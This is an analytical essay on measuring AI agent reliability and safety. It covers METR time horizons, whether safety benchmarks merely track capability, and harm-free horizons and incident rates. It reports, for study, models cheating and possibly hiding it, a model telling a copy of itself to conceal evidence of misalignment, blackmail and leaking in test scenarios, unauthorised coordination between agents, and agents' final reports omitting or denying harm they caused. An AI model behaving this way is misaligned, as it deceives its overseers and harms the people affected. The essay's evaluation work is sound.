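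Less cheating would be an encouraging sign, but it could reflect either better alignment or better concealment. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) describes a report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. In its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR found it reassuring that the model's misconduct was fairly open, since this suggested that OpenAI could also detect worse behaviour. METR said that seeing much less misconduct in future models could make it more worried, because they might have learned to evade detection. OpenAI had already reported incidents in which the model tried to tell another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR says that ordinary testing before release can't rule out concealment, because ruling it out requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

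## Does a high-reliability horizon add anything to the 50 percent trend?

A trend line at 80 or 99 percent would mostly repeat the T50 trend at shorter task lengths. Under METR's curve, the horizons can grow at different rates only if the slope, β, changes as models improve, and current data are too noisy to detect a change of plausible size. For safety specifically, counting harmful actions would be more informative than requiring a higher success rate.

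### The same line, lower down

If every agent has the same slope, every horizon is a fixed fraction of T50. With β at 0.84, T80 is T50/5.2, T95 is T50/33 and T99 is about T50/240. On METR's logarithmic chart, the T99 trend would be the T50 trend shifted down by about eight doublings. An analyst could draw it without testing agents on any more tasks.

The high-reliability horizon is still useful for deciding what to delegate, since it is minutes long where T50 is hours long. But it rises at the same rate as T50, so it can't show whether dependable behaviour is improving as fast as capability.

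A shared slope predicts held-out results better than separate slopes, and the shape of the fitted Weibull curves showed no clear change as models improved. Nguyen and Fithian also found that T50 is close to a pure measure of ability on METR's tasks. Their second model gives each AI a single unitless ability score, and after rescaling, these scores account for 99.6 percent of the variation in the logarithm of METR's T50s. A T80 or T99 calculated from a shared slope is the same score in different units.

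METR expects higher thresholds to follow the same trend as T50. This is a reasonable default, but it weakens the case for tracking T99, because the T99 trend would then add nothing to the T50 trend. METR's two-parameter curves also can't show how the trends differ if that expectation is wrong.

METR could be wrong if agents make errors at a rate that doesn't depend on task length. Suppose an agent with a T50 of 8 hours and a slope of 0.84 also fails 0.9 percent of runs because of such errors. If its developer cuts that rate to 0.1 percent, T50 rises by about 2 percent and T80 by 5 percent, but T99 rises from 8 seconds to nearly two minutes.

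This is the best argument for a T99 trend, especially if the lapses are cases of cheating or ignoring instructions. But about 1,200 independent runs of each version on easy tasks would reveal the improvement without the need to estimate a horizon, and reviewers could then read the failures to find their causes.

### A steeper slope at the same T50

Without such lapses, only a change in slope can separate the trends. The table compares two agents with a T50 of 8 hours.

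| | β = 0.84 | β = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| T80 | 92 min | 151 min |
| T95 | 14 min | 41 min |
| T99 | 2 min | 10 min |
| Success on 2-hour tasks | 76% | 84% |
| Success on 32-hour tasks | 24% | 16% |

The T50 trend would not show this change, even though T99 has grown fivefold. Because the second agent has a steeper slope and the same T50, it succeeds more often on short tasks but less often on long ones, as the last row shows.

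Evaluators could hardly detect the difference with present data. The two curves are never more than about 8 percentage points apart, and evaluators would need about 400 independent tasks for each agent to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap that size at one task length. Fitting a curve across all lengths reduces that number, but METR's suite has only 228 tasks in total. METR's 95 percent interval for Mythos Preview's T80 spans a factor of about 4, while T80 in the example grows by a factor of only 1.6.

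The estimated slope can also change by almost this much when the agent stays the same. GPT-5's slope is about 0.84 on METR's original figures, but Zhao estimates 1.11 from the same task suite. The regularisation error in METR's original fit probably explains part of the difference. The choice of tasks seems to matter too. In Zhao's fits, 15 of 32 models have a slope above 1 on the old suite, compared with 1 of 20 on the new suite. The two sets of models differ, but this is unlikely to account for the whole change.

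Even if analysts let a shared slope drift with release date, the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes could produce an apparent drift.

### Testing a safety measure against capability

A measure that improves whenever models become more capable can't show whether safety work is making a difference. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) developed a test for this problem in *Safetywashing*. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks in areas such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. To give each model a single capability score, they used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores on which models differ most. This score captured about 71 percent of the variation between models.

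The researchers then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark and calculated the correlation between the rankings. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and a negative value means more capable models tend to be less safe.

| Safety benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| MT-Bench (quality of conversation) | 0.79 |
| Chatbot Arena (users' preferences) | 0.62 |
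| Resistance to human-written jailbreaks | −0.31 |
| Lack of hazardous biology knowledge | −0.88 |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with each other. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to capability. They use "safetywashing" to mean presenting a capability gain as a safety gain.

A property can fail this test and still matter, since fewer accidents are good whatever the cause. But if a property improves with capability anyway, its improvement is not evidence that safety work succeeded, and safety researchers may do more good by working on something else. Ren and colleagues therefore recommend measures designed to exclude the effect of capability. In their example, the Brier score combines a model's accuracy with how well its stated confidence matches its results, and measuring only the error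 in confidence removes most of the effect of accuracy.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, applied a similar test to agents. They measured capability with two benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. Capability had a correlation of 0.60 with success at simulated customer-service tasks among 20 models, and of −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios among 21 models. The second correlation weakened to −0.16 when they expanded the group to 40 models, so it is unclear whether more capable models behave worse, but they did not tend to behave better in either group. Individual models also differed widely, with Mistral Large choosing blackmail or leaking in 85 percent of decisions and OpenAI's o3-mini in 1 percent.

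*PropensityBench* (2025) likewise found that a model's general capability was a poor predictor of its tendency to act unsafely. Users rated both Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 highly, but Gemini had one of the highest scores for unsafe behaviour and Claude had a much lower one. A horizon at any threshold measures task success, so it tracks capability in a way that these measures of misconduct don't.

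### Do horizons pass?

If all agents share a slope, T99 and T50 rank them identically, so their correlation is exactly 1. METR's published figures use separate slopes, but the rank correlation between T50 and T80 is still 0.94 among the six models with new-suite horizons listed earlier. Only Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro swap ranks.

The high correlation between the two horizons across six models is unsurprising, because METR calculates both from the same runs and the same curve. Six models would normally be too few to trust a correlation. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between two safety benchmarks among seven models, but it disappeared when they tested 18.

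Dividing T50 by T80 removes capability by design, as Ren and colleagues recommend. The resulting horizon ratio has a correlation of only −0.09 with T50 in the same six models. However, random numbers would also have a low correlation with T50, and Ren and colleagues warn that a low correlation doesn't prove that a benchmark is good. Most of the variation in METR's published ratios is probably noise, so the low correlation doesn't show that the ratio is a useful measure.

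Better data would reduce the noise, but the ratio would still be hard to interpret as a race between safety and capability. A constant ratio would show only that T50 and T80 had grown at the same rate, and more computing power could raise both without any safety work.

A rising ratio does not necessarily mean that capability is improving faster than safety. If a new model gets much better at eight-hour tasks and remains exactly as dependable on one-hour tasks, its ratio rises, although nobody who delegates one-hour tasks is worse off. Undetected cheating on long tasks would also raise the ratio.

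A falling ratio is the most encouraging of the three, since it could mean that developers had eliminated careless slips on short tasks. But it could also mean that progress on long tasks had stalled. Even a real gain in consistency wouldn't show that safety work caused it, because developers also have commercial reasons to make agents dependable.

Plotting success rates at fixed task lengths would be clearer than plotting the ratio. Nguyen and Fithian do this for seven lengths between 15 seconds and 16 hours, plotting the rates against each AI's release date. Such a chart shows whether a change in the ratio came from short tasks, long tasks or both, although it still measures only success.

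### What could evaluators measure instead?

Three alternatives keep human time as the unit. The table gives the minimum data each requires under the 95 percent confidence rule used for T99.

| Measure | Minimum data |
|---|---|
| Rough success rate for each task | The six to eight runs per task that METR already does |
| Success above 99% on every one of METR's 228 tasks | About 68,000 runs with no failures |
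| 99% harm-free horizon | About 300 different tasks at each length tested, with no harmful runs |
| Less than one serious incident per 100,000 hours | 300,000 hours of delegated work with no incident |

#### Success rates for each task

The easiest change would be to publish the distribution of success rates across tasks, since METR's run-level data are already public. For each band of task lengths, METR could report how many tasks an agent always, sometimes and never solves, as it did for tasks near GPT-5's 50 percent horizon. Showing that an agent is more than 99 percent reliable on every task would take about 300 runs per task, compared with METR's usual six.

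Consistency is less closely tied to capability than success is. Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. However, a distribution of passes and failures does not measure harm.

#### A harm-free horizon

A 99 percent harm-free horizon would be the task length, measured in human working time, at which an agent takes no harmful action in 99 percent of runs. If an agent took a harmful action in one in 100 eight-hour tasks, this horizon would be eight hours. If the risk were the same in every hour of human time, its 99.9 percent harm-free horizon would be about 48 minutes.

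*Beyond Task Completion* (2026) adds hazards to ordinary computer tasks, such as something on the screen that the agent should avoid. Like *Claw-Eval*, it scores any run with a forbidden event as zero, a rule that evaluators could adapt. The rule works well for training because an agent can't score highly by giving up or by finishing the job unsafely. But a horizon based on it would mostly measure success again. With a slope of 0.84, harm in 1 percent of otherwise successful runs would shorten T80 by only about 6 percent.

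Evaluators should therefore count harm separately and publish the count alongside T50, since an agent that refuses every task would have a perfect harm record. This also avoids one of T99's worst problems, because a scoring program that wrongly rejects good answers makes an agent look unreliable but not harmful. However, a harm detector with a 1 percent false alarm rate would still eliminate a 99 percent harm-free horizon.

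The tasks would take a lot of work to create and time. Measuring T99 requires very short tasks, but a reasonably safe agent's harm-free horizon could be a day or more, and METR has few tasks that long. Timing one person on each of 300 eight-hour tasks would take 2,400 hours, more than a year of full-time work, and someone would also have to build realistic hazards into every task.

Even a harm-free horizon may partly follow T50. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) audited 22 reports of agents acting outside their approved limits. Developers' figures imply that one such behaviour, unauthorised coordination between agents, was about 47 times as common on tasks the agents never solved as on tasks they solved.

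Suppose an agent causes harm in 0.1 percent of runs on tasks it can do and 4.7 percent on tasks it can't. At a length where it can do half the tasks, the overall rate is 2.4 percent. If its T50 grows about fivefold, so that it can do 80 percent of tasks of that length, the rate drops to 1 percent, even though its behaviour on each kind of task hasn't changed. Evaluators can correct for this by reporting harm separately for solved and unsolved tasks. Deliberately impossible tasks would be particularly informative.

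Bouke also proposes limiting how many attempts an agent may make. Suppose each attempt has a 0.1 percent chance of going out of bounds and a 10 percent chance of finishing the task properly, and these chances don't change between attempts. The total chance of going out of bounds then stays under 1 percent, however many attempts the agent makes. On an impossible task, the total for an agent that never gives up would pass 1 percent after about ten attempts. Evaluators should therefore record whether an agent stops and asks for help. Only 26 of the 102 evaluations in Bouke's audit treated this as a separate outcome.

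Human time may also be the wrong unit for measuring harm. An eight-hour calculation may give an agent nothing to break, while a five-minute task in a live customer database could do damage. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) instead counts the occasions on which an agent could break a safety rule. If the risk on each occasion is at least 0.1 percent, an agent that faces 100 such occasions has at least a 9.5 percent chance of breaking a rule.

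The choice of unit can change the trend. In *SafeManip* (2026), a benchmark for robots that handle objects, exposure to unsafe states fell with task length when measured per triggering event but not per run, because longer tasks contained more triggering events. A harm-free horizon should therefore come with a rate of harm per opportunity, so that readers can tell whether the system behaved more safely or the tasks gave it fewer chances to cause harm.

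#### Serious incidents per hour

Aviation regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, as Rabanser and colleagues note. The equivalent for agents would be serious incidents per hour of delegated work, where a job's hours are the time a skilled person would need to do it. Demonstrating the aviation rate would take three billion hours without an incident. Demonstrating even the much weaker standard in the table would take about 150 years of full-time work by that measure, so the data would have to come from real use. Developers and large customers could collect that much, but they would have to estimate how long ordinary jobs take people, and such estimates are less accurate than METR's timings.

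Public records can't supply the failure rate. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 reported events. In 336 of them, an agent based on generative AI took some action, and 81 of these caused actual harm. The catalogue includes only disclosed events and doesn't record how much work agents did without incident. Kumar and colleagues state that it can't support estimates of failure rates.

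Evaluators who relied on agents to report their own incidents would miss many of them. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) recreated reported incidents in simulated environments. The agent's final message omitted or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful sessions with Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and in 18 of 49 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna. Evaluators would need logs of what agents did and enough reviewers to check them.

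An incident rate also depends on the safeguards around an agent. In 20 of Bouke's 22 incidents, the environment allowed the out-of-bounds action to take effect. A company that tightened its permissions could halve its incident rate without any change in its agents' behaviour. That would be a safety gain. But to learn whether the agents had improved, the company would also have to count the attempts that its permissions blocked.
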